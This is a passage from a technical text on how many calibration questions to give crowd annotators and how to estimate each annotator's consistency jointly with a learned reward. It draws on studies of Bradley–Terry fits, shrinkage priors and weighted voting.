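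It takes far fewer questions to catch an annotator who answers without reading. With eight easy questions and one mistake allowed, someone clicking at random passes about 4 percent of the time, while an annotator with a lapse rate of 5 percent passes 98 percent of the time.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose each annotator will answer exactly 100 questions, and the analyst must decide how many of them should be calibration questions. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013) worked out the answer in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* for workers who estimate a number, such as the price of a kettle.

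In their model, worker j's answer to item i is

x = μᵢ + bⱼ + noise,

where μᵢ is the true value, bⱼ is the worker's bias (a habit of guessing too high or too low) and the noise follows a normal distribution. They studied three versions. In the bias-only model, workers have different biases but equally large noise. In the variance-only model, nobody is biased but some workers are noisier than others. The bias-variance model allows both. The size of a worker's noise is the counterpart of 1/β.

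Each of m workers answers ℓ items. Of these, k are control items, whose true values the researcher knows, and the other ℓ − k are target items from a pool of n_t. Each target therefore receives r = m(ℓ − k)/n_t answers. The researchers compared two ways of using the controls. Two-stage estimation fits each worker's parameters on the controls alone, then holds them fixed while estimating the targets. Joint estimation fits the workers' parameters and the targets together, so it also uses agreement between workers on the targets to estimate the workers' parameters.

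#### The square-root rule for two-stage estimation

For the bias-only model, the mean squared error of the two-stage estimates is exactly

(σ²/r)(1 + 1/k),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Each extra control question improves the estimate of the worker's bias, which lowers the second factor, but leaves fewer answers for the targets, which raises the first. Replacing r with m(ℓ − k)/n_t shows that the best k minimises (1 + 1/k)/(ℓ − k). The solution is close to √ℓ.

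For other models the factor becomes 1 + a/k, where a measures how badly uncertainty about a worker damages the estimates of the targets. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler calculated a = 2 for the variance-only model and a = 3 for the bias-variance model. The best number of controls is

k* = √(aℓ + a²) − a,

which is roughly √(aℓ) when the budget is large. Unlike the bias-only formula, this is an approximation that becomes exact only as r and k grow.

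They also found that, with the optimal number of control questions k*, the error is the same as if the workers' parameters were already known but each worker had answered only ℓ − 2k* target questions. The control questions take up k* of each worker's ℓ answers, and the remaining uncertainty about the workers' parameters has the same effect as losing another k*.

With ℓ = 100 and a = 3, the best k is 15. The error formula also shows how much a poor choice costs.

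| Control questions out of 100 | Increase in mean squared error over the best choice |
|---|---|
| 3 | 46% |
| 5 | 19% |
| 10 | 2% |
| 15 | 0% |
| 20 | 2% |
| 30 | 11% |
| 50 | 50% |

Asking 10 to 20 questions is nearly as good as asking 15, so the exact value of *a* hardly matters. Hettiachchi and colleagues quote the rule without *a*, as the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. That would give 10 questions instead of 15, which is 2 percent worse.

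Using the same percentage for everyone is a worse mistake. *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2016) reports that people who run crowdsourcing tasks typically use a flat 10 to 30 percent of the questions as controls. With a = 3, the square-root rule gives 5 controls out of 20 questions (25 percent), 15 out of 100 (15 percent) and 52 out of 1,000 (5 percent). A flat 20 percent suits people who answer up to about a hundred questions. For someone who answers 1,000, it raises the error by 14 percent, because the worker's parameters are already well known and the extra controls add little.

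#### Why joint estimation needs fewer controls

Under joint estimation with the bias-only model, the best number of controls is about ℓ/√n_t. This number falls as the pool of targets grows, whereas the two-stage optimum doesn't depend on the pool's size. The proof assumes that the researcher assigns targets at random and that there are as many targets as workers.

As with shared comparisons, workers' answers to the same targets show how the workers differ, in this case in their biases. The only thing these answers can't show is a shift that affects everyone equally, and every worker's control answers help to measure that one number. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler found that one control question per worker is enough when the pool is very large.

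The number of calibration questions needed depends on how well the assignments connect the workers. The error grows when the network of workers and targets splits into loosely connected clusters, which random assignment generally avoids.

They could not prove a similar formula for the models in which noise differs between workers. In simulations, the best number of calibration questions followed ℓ√(a/n_t), where a was about 3 for the bias-variance model.

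#### Simulations, and what a wrong model does

The simulations drew true values and biases from normal distributions and averaged the error over 500 random trials for each setting. When the researchers fitted the same model that had generated the data, the best number of controls closely matched the theory for both methods. Joint estimation depended less on controls, since its error barely changed when k was small.

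They then simulated workers with biases but deliberately fitted the variance-only model, which assumes that nobody is biased. The optimal number of controls stayed close to √(2ℓ) for two-stage estimation but rose to almost half the budget for joint estimation. Even with the best number of controls, joint estimation did significantly worse than two-stage estimation.

Joint estimation went wrong because it treats agreement among workers as evidence of accuracy. If the model leaves out something the workers have in common, the fit treats that as truth, and only a large number of controls can outweigh it. The researchers recommend a minimal number of controls when the model holds well, and either two-stage estimation or a better model when it doesn't. But an analyst who has asked only a minimal number of controls has little data to judge whether the model holds well.

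#### Prices and football scores

Liu, Steyvers and Ihler also tested the rules on two sets of real estimates. In the first, 155 undergraduates guessed the prices of 80 household items. In the second, 386 people predicted the point difference in 245 American football games, and the researchers used bookmakers' point spreads as the true values. They split the items at random into controls and targets and varied k, using the bias-only model for both methods.

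On the football data, the best number of controls matched the theory surprisingly well. On the price data it was higher than predicted, which the researchers attributed to an unknown flaw in the model. Following the rule anyway added little error, because the error varied only slightly with k.

In one dataset, every student underestimated prices, so the bias-only model did much better than the variance-only one. In the other, the football forecasters had no systematic bias but differed in how noisy they were, so the variance-only model did better. The full bias-variance model was best when each worker answered many items, but not always when they answered few, because it then had too many parameters to fit. Reward learning involves a similar choice about whether to fit λ, or a bias towards one side, for each annotator. With 20 answers per person, the simpler model may predict better even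 if it is wrong.

### What carries over to comparisons

The rules assume that workers give numerical answers on a continuous scale with normally distributed noise. A reward learner instead collects binary answers to comparisons that an algorithm picked, so only part of the theory applies.

The square-root rule survives best. The general form of the two-stage theorem requires only a smooth model, and the logistic choice curve is smooth. Putting that curve into the formula for a gives

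a = (1 + x²p(1 − p))/0.44,

where x is the scaled gap of the target comparison, p is the chance of a correct answer to it, and the calibration questions are anchors at the best difficulty. This runs from 2.3 for ties to 3.3 for targets with a scaled gap of 2.4, which is close to the Gaussian values of 2 and 3. For a budget of 100 it means 13 to 15 anchors. With the ladder of gaps in place of ideal questions, a rises to between 4 and 6 and the best number to between 17 and 19.

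But the approximation is less reliable for comparisons than for numerical estimates. How much a comparison reveals about an annotator's noise depends on its difficulty, whereas every numerical control item gives the same information about a worker's Gaussian noise. Fifteen numerical answers always give a finite estimate of the noise, but an annotator will answer 15 ideal anchors without a mistake 27 percent of the time, which leaves no finite estimate. The theorem also assumes many answers for each target. A reward learner may have only one answer per comparison and rely on a reward model to pool them. In that case, the relevant figure is the number of answers per parameter of the reward model.

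The rule for joint estimation applies much less well to active reward learning. It relies on many workers answering each randomly assigned target, but an active learner often gives each pair to one person and tends to choose close pairs. Even if the analyst knew the gaps exactly, 85 target answers at a scaled gap of 0.5 would provide only as much information about β as 11 ideal anchors. In practice the analyst has to estimate the gaps, so the answers provide less information than that. The small number of controls that the joint rule recommends is therefore best treated as a lower limit here.

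The warning about wrong models applies fully to joint fits. Leaving out lapses, or treating two groups with different tastes as one noisy group, is the same kind of mistake as ignoring bias in the simulated fit.

### Is a rough β good enough?

For a project with a budget of 100 answers per annotator, 1,000 target comparisons and a = 3, the two-stage rule gives about 15 calibration questions and the joint rule gives 5 to 6. At the best difficulty, the relative standard error of the β estimate is about 39 percent with 15 questions and more than 60 percent with 5 or 6 questions taken alone. Whether this precision is enough depends on how the learner uses β.

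#### For weighting answers

When the learner combines several annotators' answers about a close comparison, the best weight for each answer is proportional to the annotator's β. If the weights have independent random errors of relative size s, the combined answers keep about 1/(1 + s²) of their information, which is 87 percent for s = 0.39. The loss is small because overweighting one annotator partly offsets underweighting another, and both annotators' answers still move the estimate in the right direction.

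The alternative is to give everyone the same weight. If half the annotators have β = 0.5 and half have β = 2, equal weights keep 74 percent of the information that perfect weights would provide. Calibration uses 15 of every 100 answers and keeps 87 percent of the information in the rest, which also leaves about 74 percent overall. So with a fourfold difference between annotators, asking 15 gold questions does about as well as equal weights. With a tenfold difference (β of 0.2 and 2), equal weights keep only 60 percent and calibration is clearly worthwhile. If everyone is within a factor of two, calibration needs another justification, such as catching people who answer backwards or choosing better comparisons.

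Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Stability of Weighted Majority Voting under Estimated Weights*, studied the same question for votes on an answer that is either right or wrong. Each voter's weight is the log-odds of that voter being right. A small error in a weight doesn't affect the group's accuracy until it changes which side wins some vote, so accuracy changes in steps. In their numerical examples, overestimating a voter did more harm than underestimating one, so they advise leaning towards underestimates. They also proved a limit on the loss of accuracy. For four voters with expected accuracies of 80, 75, 70 and 60 percent, each uncertain by up to 5 points either way, the limit is 5 percentage points.

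Large estimation errors can still reduce accuracy substantially. In another of their examples, three voters are right 60, 60 and 90 percent of the time, and the best rule is to always follow the third. If the estimates are instead 80, 60 and 80 percent, the first two can outvote the third, and the group's accuracy falls from 90 to 79 percent.

The proof assumes that accuracy estimates are right on average, meaning that voters rated at 80 percent are right 80 percent of the time. Raw scores on a short test break this assumption. People who get ten out of ten are, on average, right less than 100 percent of the time, so the test overrates the people whose votes will count most.

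#### For an absolute scale

A rough estimate of β is much less useful when the learner needs the reward in fixed units. With a standard error of 39 percent, an annotator whose β is 1 could easily be estimated at 1.39 or 0.61. A reward gap of 1 would then be estimated as 0.72 or 1.64. That error carries over to any trade-off with a quantity in fixed units, such as the cost of a question. Unlike errors in weights, it doesn't average out over more target comparisons, because it scales the reward gap in every comparison by the same factor.

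A panel can solve this with fewer questions per annotator. Once shared comparisons have fixed the ratios between annotators' β values, every anchor answer helps estimate their common scale. Twenty annotators with 15 anchors each provide 300 answers, which determine the scale to about 9 percent. Adding annotators won't correct errors in the anchors' stated gaps.

### Using estimates from a short test

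Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, analyzed weighted voting on binary questions when the only evidence about each voter is a score on m questions with known answers. They showed that no rule for turning scores into votes is best for every mix of voters, and compared three ways of setting weights. The direct method puts the observed accuracy into the log-odds formula, so a perfect score gets an infinite weight. A more cautious method uses the observed accuracy minus one half, which can't exceed 0.5. The third method is Bayesian and starts from a prior belief about accuracy.

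They simulated panels of five voters. In one experiment, they chose the voters' accuracies to make the cautious formula perform as badly as possible relative to the log-odds formula, and the direct method still needed about 13 test questions per voter to overtake the cautious formula. In the second, they drew accuracies at random between 0 and 1, and the direct method needed about 60, which surprised them. The Bayesian method was the best of the three throughout the second experiment, where its prior was correct. These numbers fit poorly with the square-root rule. A project with 15 gold questions per annotator may be in the range where log-odds weights do worse than cruder ones.

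The paper's formal guarantees are too weak to plan with. The first theorem guarantees accurate weights if the number of questions times the voter's error rate is large enough. For five voters who are each right 92 percent of the time, guaranteeing with 95 percent confidence that every weight is within 0.5 of its true value would take more than 6,000 questions per voter, whereas the usual large-sample approximation suggests about 350. A second theorem lets the analyst judge from the scores alone whether to trust the weights, but getting its error guarantee down to 5 percent for five voters takes 10,000 questions each. The first theorem's condition is still useful because it shows that accuracy depends on the expected number of mistakes in the test, which is small for a good annotator.

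Selecting annotators also depends on the length of the test. Li and Liu (2015), in *Cheaper and Better*, ranked workers by their scores on n control questions and then chose the group expected to vote most accurately, subject to a limit on its size. For two-way questions, a worker with observed accuracy w scores

(2w − 1)² − 4w(1 − w)/(n − 1).

The second term is a penalty for uncertainty. For a worker who got 70 percent of the control questions right, it lowers the score from 0.16 to 0.07 with ten questions and to 0.14 with 45. But the formula estimates zero uncertainty for a worker who got all ten right, so that worker receives no penalty and the perfect-score problem remains.

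In simulations with 31 workers, 1,000 two-way items and ten control questions, this method always chose fewer than ten workers and did better than using as many of the top-ranked workers as the budget allowed. When Li and Liu varied n from 3 to 45, every method improved as n grew, and the penalty mattered less. On three real datasets, also with ten control questions, small selected groups matched or beat larger ones. Log-odds weights sometimes did worse than linear ones on these datasets, because accuracy estimated from ten questions is often close to 0 or 1. Limiting the extreme weights or asking more control questions helped.

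In preference work, keeping only the top handful of annotators also discards everyone else's preferences. Accuracy figures don't reflect this loss, and a score out of ten is a weak reason to accept it.

### Stopping early

So far every worker has answered the same number of questions, but an analyst who looks at each answer as it arrives can often stop sooner. Suppose the aim is to separate workers who are right 90 percent of the time from those who are right 60 percent of the time, with a 5 percent chance of error either way. A fixed-length test needs about 20 questions. Wald's sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough in either direction, needs about ten on average.

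Bragg and colleagues built a system that decides after every answer whether to give a worker a gold question, give them real work, or dismiss them. It assumes two kinds of worker, skilful and unskilful, and allows for workers who start well and later begin to guess. It learns from experience how common each kind is and how often workers leave or start guessing.

In the simulations, the system tested new workers at the start and then made about one question in six a gold question. A wrong answer triggered more tests. If workers never got worse, the best plan was to test only at the start. One of the fixed rules used for comparison shows the system's advantage. It gave four gold questions and dismissed anyone who missed more than one, so an unskilled worker who is right 60 percent of the time would pass 48 percent of the time.

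The researchers then replayed real answers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where workers were asked to match a phrase in a sentence to the right Wikipedia page. The target accuracy was 85 percent, and the fixed rule gave seven gold questions at the start. Each cell in the table shows the accuracy of the answers collected, with the number of answers in brackets.

| Dataset | Adaptive testing | One test at the start | No testing |
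|---|---|---|---|
| LinWiki | 90.8% (2,656) | 87.5% (2,895) | 79.8% (3,857) |
| Rajpal | 87.7% (6,867) | 86.8% (7,629) | 84.9% (8,885) |
| LinTag | 79.6% (1,253) | 78.4% (2,842) | 76.3% (3,999) |

Adaptive testing always gave the most accurate answers but also the fewest. It helped most on LinWiki, where some inaccurate workers answered a great many questions. In the other two datasets, such workers tended to leave on their own. On LinTag, few workers could reach 85 percent accuracy, and no method of testing could make up for that. The datasets did not record the order of the answers, so the replay shuffled them and could not show how the methods handle workers whose accuracy declines over time.

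*Quizz* (Ipeirotis and Gabrilovich, 2014) handled the same choice with a measure closer to expected information gain. It recruited unpaid volunteers through online advertisements and mixed calibration questions, which had known answers, with collection questions, which did not. After each answer, the system updated a probability distribution over the user's accuracy and calculated how many bits another answer would provide on average. For a two-way question, ten right out of ten gives about 0.64 bits, compared with 1 bit if the user's accuracy were assumed to be 100%. The system then subtracted one standard deviation, so it valued a little-tested user less than a well-tested one with the same share of correct answers. It also planned for the chance that users would leave, which rose when they got answers wrong or received no feedback.

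Sorting people into good and bad is easier than measuring β, and neither system tries to measure it. A simple stopping rule for estimating β is to keep asking questions until the annotator has made a set number of mistakes. At the best difficulty, five mistakes give a relative standard error of about 20 percent, and the estimate can't be infinite. The rule needs an upper limit on the number of questions, because a very consistent annotator may need hundreds of questions to make five mistakes. Reaching the limit shows that the annotator's β is high, which is often all the information the learner needs.

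Stopping early distorts simple estimates. A worker who is right 60 percent of the time will get the first four questions right 13 percent of the time, and an analyst who stops there will record perfect accuracy. The analyst should fix the stopping rule in advance, mix a few gold questions into the later work, and include those answers in the final estimate. Bragg and colleagues point out that gold questions suit only tasks with objective answers, which limits how far their results apply to preferences.

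## Estimating each annotator's consistency together with the reward

After 15 gold questions, an annotator's β is still uncertain by about 39 percent. If the same person has also answered 85 target comparisons, joint estimation can use those answers to improve the estimate.

### The joint likelihood

Let r_i be the reward of option i, and let β_a and λ_a be the noise parameters of annotator a. When annotator a picks i over j, the answer adds

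log[λ_a/2 + (1 − λ_a)σ(β_a(r_i − r_j))]

to the log-likelihood, which is the sum of these terms over all answers. Calibration questions use the same formula and differ only in what the analyst knows about the gap, r_i − r_j.

| Question | Gap in the formula |
|---|---|
| Target comparison | Unknown, so the fit estimates it |
| Repeated comparison | The same unknown gap as at the first showing |
| Gold question | Unknown, but positive in favour of the better option |
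| Anchor comparison | The stated value |
| Easy calibration question | So wide that σ(βΔ) is 1, which leaves only λ |

A correct answer to an easy question adds log(1 − λ/2) to the log-likelihood, and a mistake adds log(λ/2). Most projects should fit a single λ for the whole panel.

The rewards also need a penalty or prior to keep them finite. *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013), which introduced Crowd-BT, adds an imaginary option to the data and treats every real option as having beaten it once and lost to it once.

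### A fit, step by step

The usual procedure alternates between the rewards and the annotators.

1. Fix the scale, since answers alone cannot separate β from the unit of reward. With anchors, hold their gaps at the stated values. Without them, make the logarithms of all the β values sum to zero.
2. Give every annotator a starting β, either the same value for everyone or a value based on gold questions.
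3. Hold every β fixed and update the rewards. This is an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, except that the formula multiplies each gap by the β of the person who answered.
4. Hold the rewards fixed and update each β. This involves one unknown per annotator and only that annotator's answers.
5. Rescale to match the convention, then go back to step 3 until the values stop changing.
6. Calculate the uncertainty of each β.

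For an annotator who never lapses, step 4 solves for the β that makes the sum of Δ × (y − p) over the annotator's answers zero. Δ is the gap in favour of the better option, y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a mistake, and p is the predicted chance of being correct. If the annotator makes more mistakes than predicted, β falls, and mistakes on wide gaps lower it most.

In the earlier example of shared comparisons, annotator 1 picks the better option 88 percent of the time on pair 1 and 73 percent on pair 2, while annotator 2 does so 73 and 62 percent of the time. If both annotators start at β = 1, the first reward update gives reward gaps of 1.42 for pair 1 and 0.74 for pair 2. Updating β with those gaps gives 1.39 for annotator 1 and 0.70 for annotator 2, which become 1.41 and 0.71 after rescaling. A second reward update moves the gaps to 1.41 and 0.71, and further rounds change nothing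 to two decimal places.

On real data, the fit converges more slowly and can stop at the wrong answer. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, analysed this alternation for a model that gives each annotator a β and allows several shapes of noise, including the logistic one without lapses. They proved that steps 3 and 4 are each convex, so neither has a false optimum, but that the joint problem is not convex. If the fit starts close enough to the truth, it converges steadily to within a statistical error that shrinks with more answers. Adding a lapse rate makes the separate steps non-convex too, so it is worth running the fit from several starting points.

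### Where the fit starts

The starting values matter most when some annotators answer backwards. Chen and colleagues tested two starting points for η, the chance that an annotator gives the Bradley–Terry answer rather than its reverse. One version started η at 1 for everyone, and the other started it from each annotator's score on five gold pairs. The simulation had 100 objects and 100 annotators, with ten people judging each of 400 pairs. The table shows the share of all pairs that the fitted scores put in the right order.

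| Average reliability of the annotators | Bradley–Terry without η | Start with η = 1 | Start from five gold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91% | 88% | 90% | 90% |
| 67% | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 50% | 54% | 85% | 85% |
| 33% | 17% | 11% | 90% |
| 17% | 14% | 12% | 88% |

Five gold pairs made no difference until most annotators did worse than chance. Then the fit that started with all annotators equally reliable learned the ranking almost exactly backwards, while the fit that started from the gold pairs recovered the correct ranking. Five questions are far too few to measure an annotator's reliability well, but enough to show whether most annotators tend to pick the right answer or the wrong one.

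Chen and colleagues suggest that a project without experts can treat a pair as gold if more than ten annotators have judged it and at least 90 percent agree. This gives usable starting values when most annotators are reliable, but it can't correct a majority that is wrong.

### Reporting the uncertainty

An estimate of β is of little use without a margin of error. *Comprehensive and Reliable Crowd Assessment Algorithms* (Joglekar, Garcia-Molina and Parameswaran, 2014) compares a worker who gets one of three tasks wrong with a worker who gets ten of 30 wrong. Both have an estimated error rate of one third, but only the second result is a good reason to dismiss someone. They point out that expectation-maximisation, a common algorithm for estimating worker error rates and correct answers together, produces estimates without confidence intervals and may converge to a local optimum.

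Treating the fitted rewards as exact makes the margin of error for β too small. Suppose two annotators with the same β answer a set of pairs equally often, and nothing else in the data constrains the reward gaps. If one β is held fixed as the reference, then under the usual large-sample approximation, uncertainty about the gaps halves the information about the ratio of the other β to it. The correct standard error is therefore about 41 percent larger than the one that ignores this uncertainty. A simple way to include the uncertainty is to resample the pairs at random, repeat the whole fit a few hundred times, and report the spread of each β.

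Joglekar and colleagues also show how to estimate error rates from agreement alone, with no reward model. If three workers make independent errors on the same tasks, worker 1's error rate is

p₁ = 1/2 − (1/2)√[(2q₁₂ − 1)(2q₁₃ − 1)/(2q₂₃ − 1)],

where q₁₂ is the share of tasks on which workers 1 and 2 agree. If the agreement rates are q₁₂ = 74 percent, q₁₃ = 66 percent and q₂₃ = 62 percent, the three workers have error rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent. With three simulated workers and 100 tasks, the average width of a 50 percent confidence interval was 7 percentage points, which corresponds to about 20 points for a 95 percent interval. The formula assumes that all tasks are equally hard, so on comparisons it is only a rough check of the order in which a fit ranks annotators.

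### Annotators with few answers

Many annotators in a large project answer only a handful of questions, too few to estimate their β well. A population prior addresses this by modeling the annotators' β values as draws from a common distribution. The usual choice is a normal distribution for log β with mean μ and standard deviation τ, because β is positive and differences between people are multiplicative. With τ = 0.5, about two-thirds of annotators have a β between 0.6 and 1.65 times the median.

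The prior adds −(log β_a − μ)²/(2τ²) to the log-likelihood for each annotator. This pulls each estimate of log β_a towards the group mean μ. The effect, called shrinkage, matters most for annotators with little data.

Take the annotator from earlier who gets 10 out of 10 anchors right, each with a gap of 2.4, and so has an infinite estimate of β. For a panel with a typical β of 1 and τ = 0.5, the most probable value of β is 1.35. The 95 percent interval runs from about 0.6 to 3.1, so the perfect score has mainly ruled out low values. The same calculation for other scores gives:

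| Correct answers | Estimate without the prior | Estimate with the prior |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | Infinite | 1.35 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| 7 of 10 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| 98 of 100 | 1.62 | 1.53 |

The last annotator has answered enough questions that the prior changes the estimate by only about 5 percent.

When the estimate of log β is roughly normal, there is a short formula. The person's own estimate gets the weight

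ω = τ²/(τ² + V),

where V is its sampling variance, and the group mean gets the rest. Fifteen ideal anchors give V = 0.15, so with τ = 0.5 the annotator's own data get 62 percent of the weight. With 100 anchors they get 92 percent. The formula doesn't work for a perfect score, so short tests need the full calculation.

The analyst also has to estimate τ from the panel. The perfect scorer's estimated β is 1.11 if τ is 0.25 and 1.79 if τ is 1. It is better to choose the μ and τ that make the whole panel's answers most probable after averaging over each person's unknown β, because taking the variance of the raw estimates won't work when some of them are infinite. A panel of five or six people can't determine τ well, so it is best to report results for a few plausible values.

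A prior on log β also assumes that nobody answers backwards. Someone who gets 2 of 10 right would receive β = 0.35 and a small positive weight, even though the answers look reversed. Before fitting this model, the analyst should check the gold scores for anyone well below 50 percent.

### Reliability, consistency or signed trust

Crowd-BT's η in effect measures lapses, while the β in Jin and colleagues' model measures consistency. If the goal is only to rank items, the choice between them often matters little. Jin and colleagues simulated nine annotators, three accurate and six less so, who followed the β model exactly and judged 20 items with scores between 0 and 1. The table shows Kendall's tau averaged over 100 runs, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is a random one.

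| β of the accurate and less accurate groups | Average answers per annotator | No annotator noise | Crowd-BT | Separate β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0.25 | 304 | 0.879 | 0.962 | 0.964 |
| 10 and 0.25 | 76 | 0.712 | 0.884 | 0.882 |
| 2.5 and 1 | 304 | 0.863 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| 2.5 and 1 | 76 | 0.708 | 0.696 | 0.702 |
| 2.5 and 2.5 | 76 | 0.820 | 0.803 | 0.807 |

Crowd-BT nearly matched the model that generated the data. Modelling the annotators helped a great deal when their consistency differed fortyfold. When it differed by a factor of 2.5 and each annotator gave about 76 answers, modelling them made the ranking slightly worse, because the extra parameters added more error than they removed. Neither method used a population prior, which would probably have reduced this loss in ranking quality.

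On real data, Crowd-BT did slightly better than a β-type model. Chen and colleagues asked 624 people which of two texts was harder to read, using 491 documents with known reading levels, and collected 12,728 comparisons. With the best penalty for each method, Crowd-BT ordered 69.8 percent of document pairs correctly. A model with a separate noise variance for each annotator in the logistic formula, which plays the same role as β, got 68.6 percent, and plain Bradley–Terry got 68.2 percent. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting did worst, at 67.0 percent. About half the annotators were estimated to be perfect, but nobody could give more than 40 answers, so each person's parameter was estimated from little data.

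Chen and colleagues also varied how often annotators judged the same pair, keeping the total at 4,000 simulated answers.

| Design | Pairs in the right order | Correlation between fitted and true η |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 pairs, one answer each | 95.5% | 0.956 |
| 400 pairs, ten answers each | 89.3% | 0.957 |
| 200 pairs, 20 answers each | 79.3% | 0.972 |

More overlap between annotators slightly improved the estimates of their consistency but made the estimates of the items much worse. A few shared comparisons are enough to put annotators on one scale, and beyond that new pairs are usually a better use of the budget.

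Later work also estimates workers' reliability and the quality of the objects together, but with different estimators. *Ranking a Set of Objects using Heterogeneous Workers* (Nordio, Tarable and Leonardi, 2025) is one example. These methods rank a fixed list of items, whereas reward learning needs a function that scores options nobody has compared.

Hosseini and colleagues extend the β model to that case. They give each annotator a signed "trust" value in place of β and train it alongside a neural reward model. The method passes trust through a function that levels off at ±1, then divides by the largest trust on the panel. They added it to PEBBLE, a method that learns a reward from comparisons while training the robot, and tested it in simulation. In one robot-arm task, three of the four annotators were reliable and one always leaned towards the worse option. The new method succeeded about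 85 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for a robot trained on the true reward. PEBBLE alone had a success rate near zero, and the best competing method, which tries to filter out individual bad answers, reached about half the new method's rate.

An annotator who answered backwards was often more useful than one who answered at random, because the method can flip reversed answers but can't recover anything from random ones. In a simulated walking task with 500 comparisons, a panel of two reliable, two random and one reversed annotator scored 533, while a panel of two reliable and three random annotators scored 263. This advantage disappeared by 3,000 comparisons.

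In Hosseini and colleagues' robot tests, all reliable annotators had the same β, while random annotators had a β of 0 and reversed ones had a β of −1. The results therefore show that the method can sort annotators into three types, but they are weak evidence of how well it measures differences between reliable people. Trust levels off near 1, so reliable annotators tend to get similar trust values. In a separate simulation without a robot, however, a reversed annotator's trust shrank in proportion when the researchers set β to −0.5 or −0.25.

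The walking task also allows a comparison of the two noise models. A version that used Crowd-BT's kind of reliability with the same neural network levelled off at a score of about 850 and later dropped to roughly 700, while signed trust held at about 950. But the simulated annotators followed the β model, and the people who judged reading difficulty may not have. With enough easy calibration questions, an analyst can fit β with a lapse rate instead of choosing between the two models.

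### The same idea for ratings

*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applies shrinkage when people rate single responses on a scale of 0 to 100. The name stands for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, where "empirical Bayes" means that the prior comes from the data. For each person, the method fits a line that converts the reward model's score into that person's rating. The slope measures how much the person stretches the scale, and the offset measures how generous they are. The method then shrinks both towards the group average using the weight ω given above, and leaves the reward model unchanged.

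Raj tested it on 1,394 people in the PRISM dataset, using ratings that the fit had not seen.

| Calibration | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| Separate line for each person, no shrinkage | 23.73 |
| Separate line for each person, with shrinkage | 23.33 |

Shrinkage reduced the error by 8.6 percent compared with one line for everyone, and by 9.7 percent on PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful content was. Shrinkage helped most for people with few ratings. Separate lines without shrinkage needed about 20 ratings per person to match the shared line, while the shrunk lines did better than the shared line from five ratings. At about three ratings, however, even the shrunk lines did worse than the shared line.

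Little of this gain would carry over to comparisons. Shrinking only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5 percent, compared with 0.7 percent for shrinking only the slopes. In a comparison, one person judges both options, so a generous or harsh offset cancels out. The slope also differs from β, since someone can use the whole scale and still be erratic. The closest counterpart to β would be the slope divided by the spread of the person's random errors. When Raj used the method on MultiPref, a dataset with ordered preference categories, the gain was 0.5 percent instead of the predicted 18 percent.

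The model predicted the preferred option in 68.3 percent of pairs both before and after shrinkage, because shrinkage applies a line with a positive slope, which never changes the order of two options. For a single annotator with fixed rewards, β does not change the order either. A better β improves the predicted probabilities and the weight of each answer, so accuracy on pairs is a poor measure of whether β was worth fitting.

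Raj found that shrinkage improved predictions for 72 percent of people and worsened them for 28 percent. It changes estimates most for people with few ratings, so if a minority group contributes less data, its members' estimates lose more of what sets them apart. Raj recommends checking such groups separately when decisions depend on unusual raters.

### When the reward model is wrong

In a joint fit, the learned reward decides which answers count as mistakes. If the reward is wrong, a good annotator looks careless.

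Suppose an annotator has β = 1 and every pair has a true gap of 2, so the annotator picks the better option 88 percent of the time. The reward model predicts gaps of the right size but gets the direction wrong on one pair in five. The annotator then agrees with the model only 73 percent of the time, and fitting β to these answers gives 0.49. An annotator with a β of 0.5, paired with a perfect reward model, would produce almost the same estimate.

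| | Good annotator, poor reward model | Noisy annotator, good reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reward model | 73% | 73% |
| Same answer on a repeat | 79% | 61% |
| Correct on gold questions with a gap of 2 | 88% | 73% |

Repeated questions separate the two cases, as in the earlier test of fit. With 50 repeats, the difference between 79 and 61 percent is about 2.6 standard errors, and 50 gold questions separate the cases about as well.

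Adding gold questions to the joint likelihood isn't enough, because the target comparisons outnumber them. With 15 gold answers at 88 percent and 85 target answers at 73 percent, the joint estimate of β rises only from 0.49 to 0.55. The analyst has to fit β separately on the gold questions and compare the results, or change the model. One option is to model each pair's reward gap as the reward model's prediction plus an error term that stays the same each time anyone sees the pair. The analyst can then estimate the size of these errors from repeated questions and comparisons shared between annotators. Without such data, the fit can't separate the error term from the annotator's noise, because both flatten the choice curve.

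The damage is worse when annotators do different kinds of work. Suppose two annotators both have β = 1, but one judges poems and the other judges code. The reward model gets 95 percent of directions right on poems and 75 percent right on code. The annotators' fitted β values are then 0.84 and 0.40. The next reward update gives the code annotator's answers less than half the weight of the poetry annotator's, even though those are the answers that could correct the model's mistakes about code.

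Answers from people with unusual preferences lose weight in the same way. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues, 2025) tested rules for filtering out unreliable annotators on subjective tasks and found that the rules often remove people who disagree. A low β has a similar but milder effect, because it discounts these people's answers without removing them from the dataset.

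One remedy is to let the reward differ between groups. *Labels have Human Values* (Parappan and Henao, 2026) sorts answers into groups with similar values, using the annotators' written reasons, their backgrounds or an expert list of values. Each group gets its own adjustment to the reward model and its own temperature, the inverse of β. Pooling answers also helps when individuals have answered few questions. But backgrounds may be a weak guide to individuals. In Raj's analysis of PRISM, which compared six personal characteristics with the fitted lines, only the link between gender and the offset survived a correction for multiple tests, and it explained less than 2 percent of the variation.

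### Joint or two-stage estimation

The information joint estimation gets from the target comparisons depends on how hard those comparisons are. If the learner knows the gaps well, 85 target answers provide as much information about β as 82 ideal anchors when the scaled gaps are around 2, but as much as 11 when they are 0.5.

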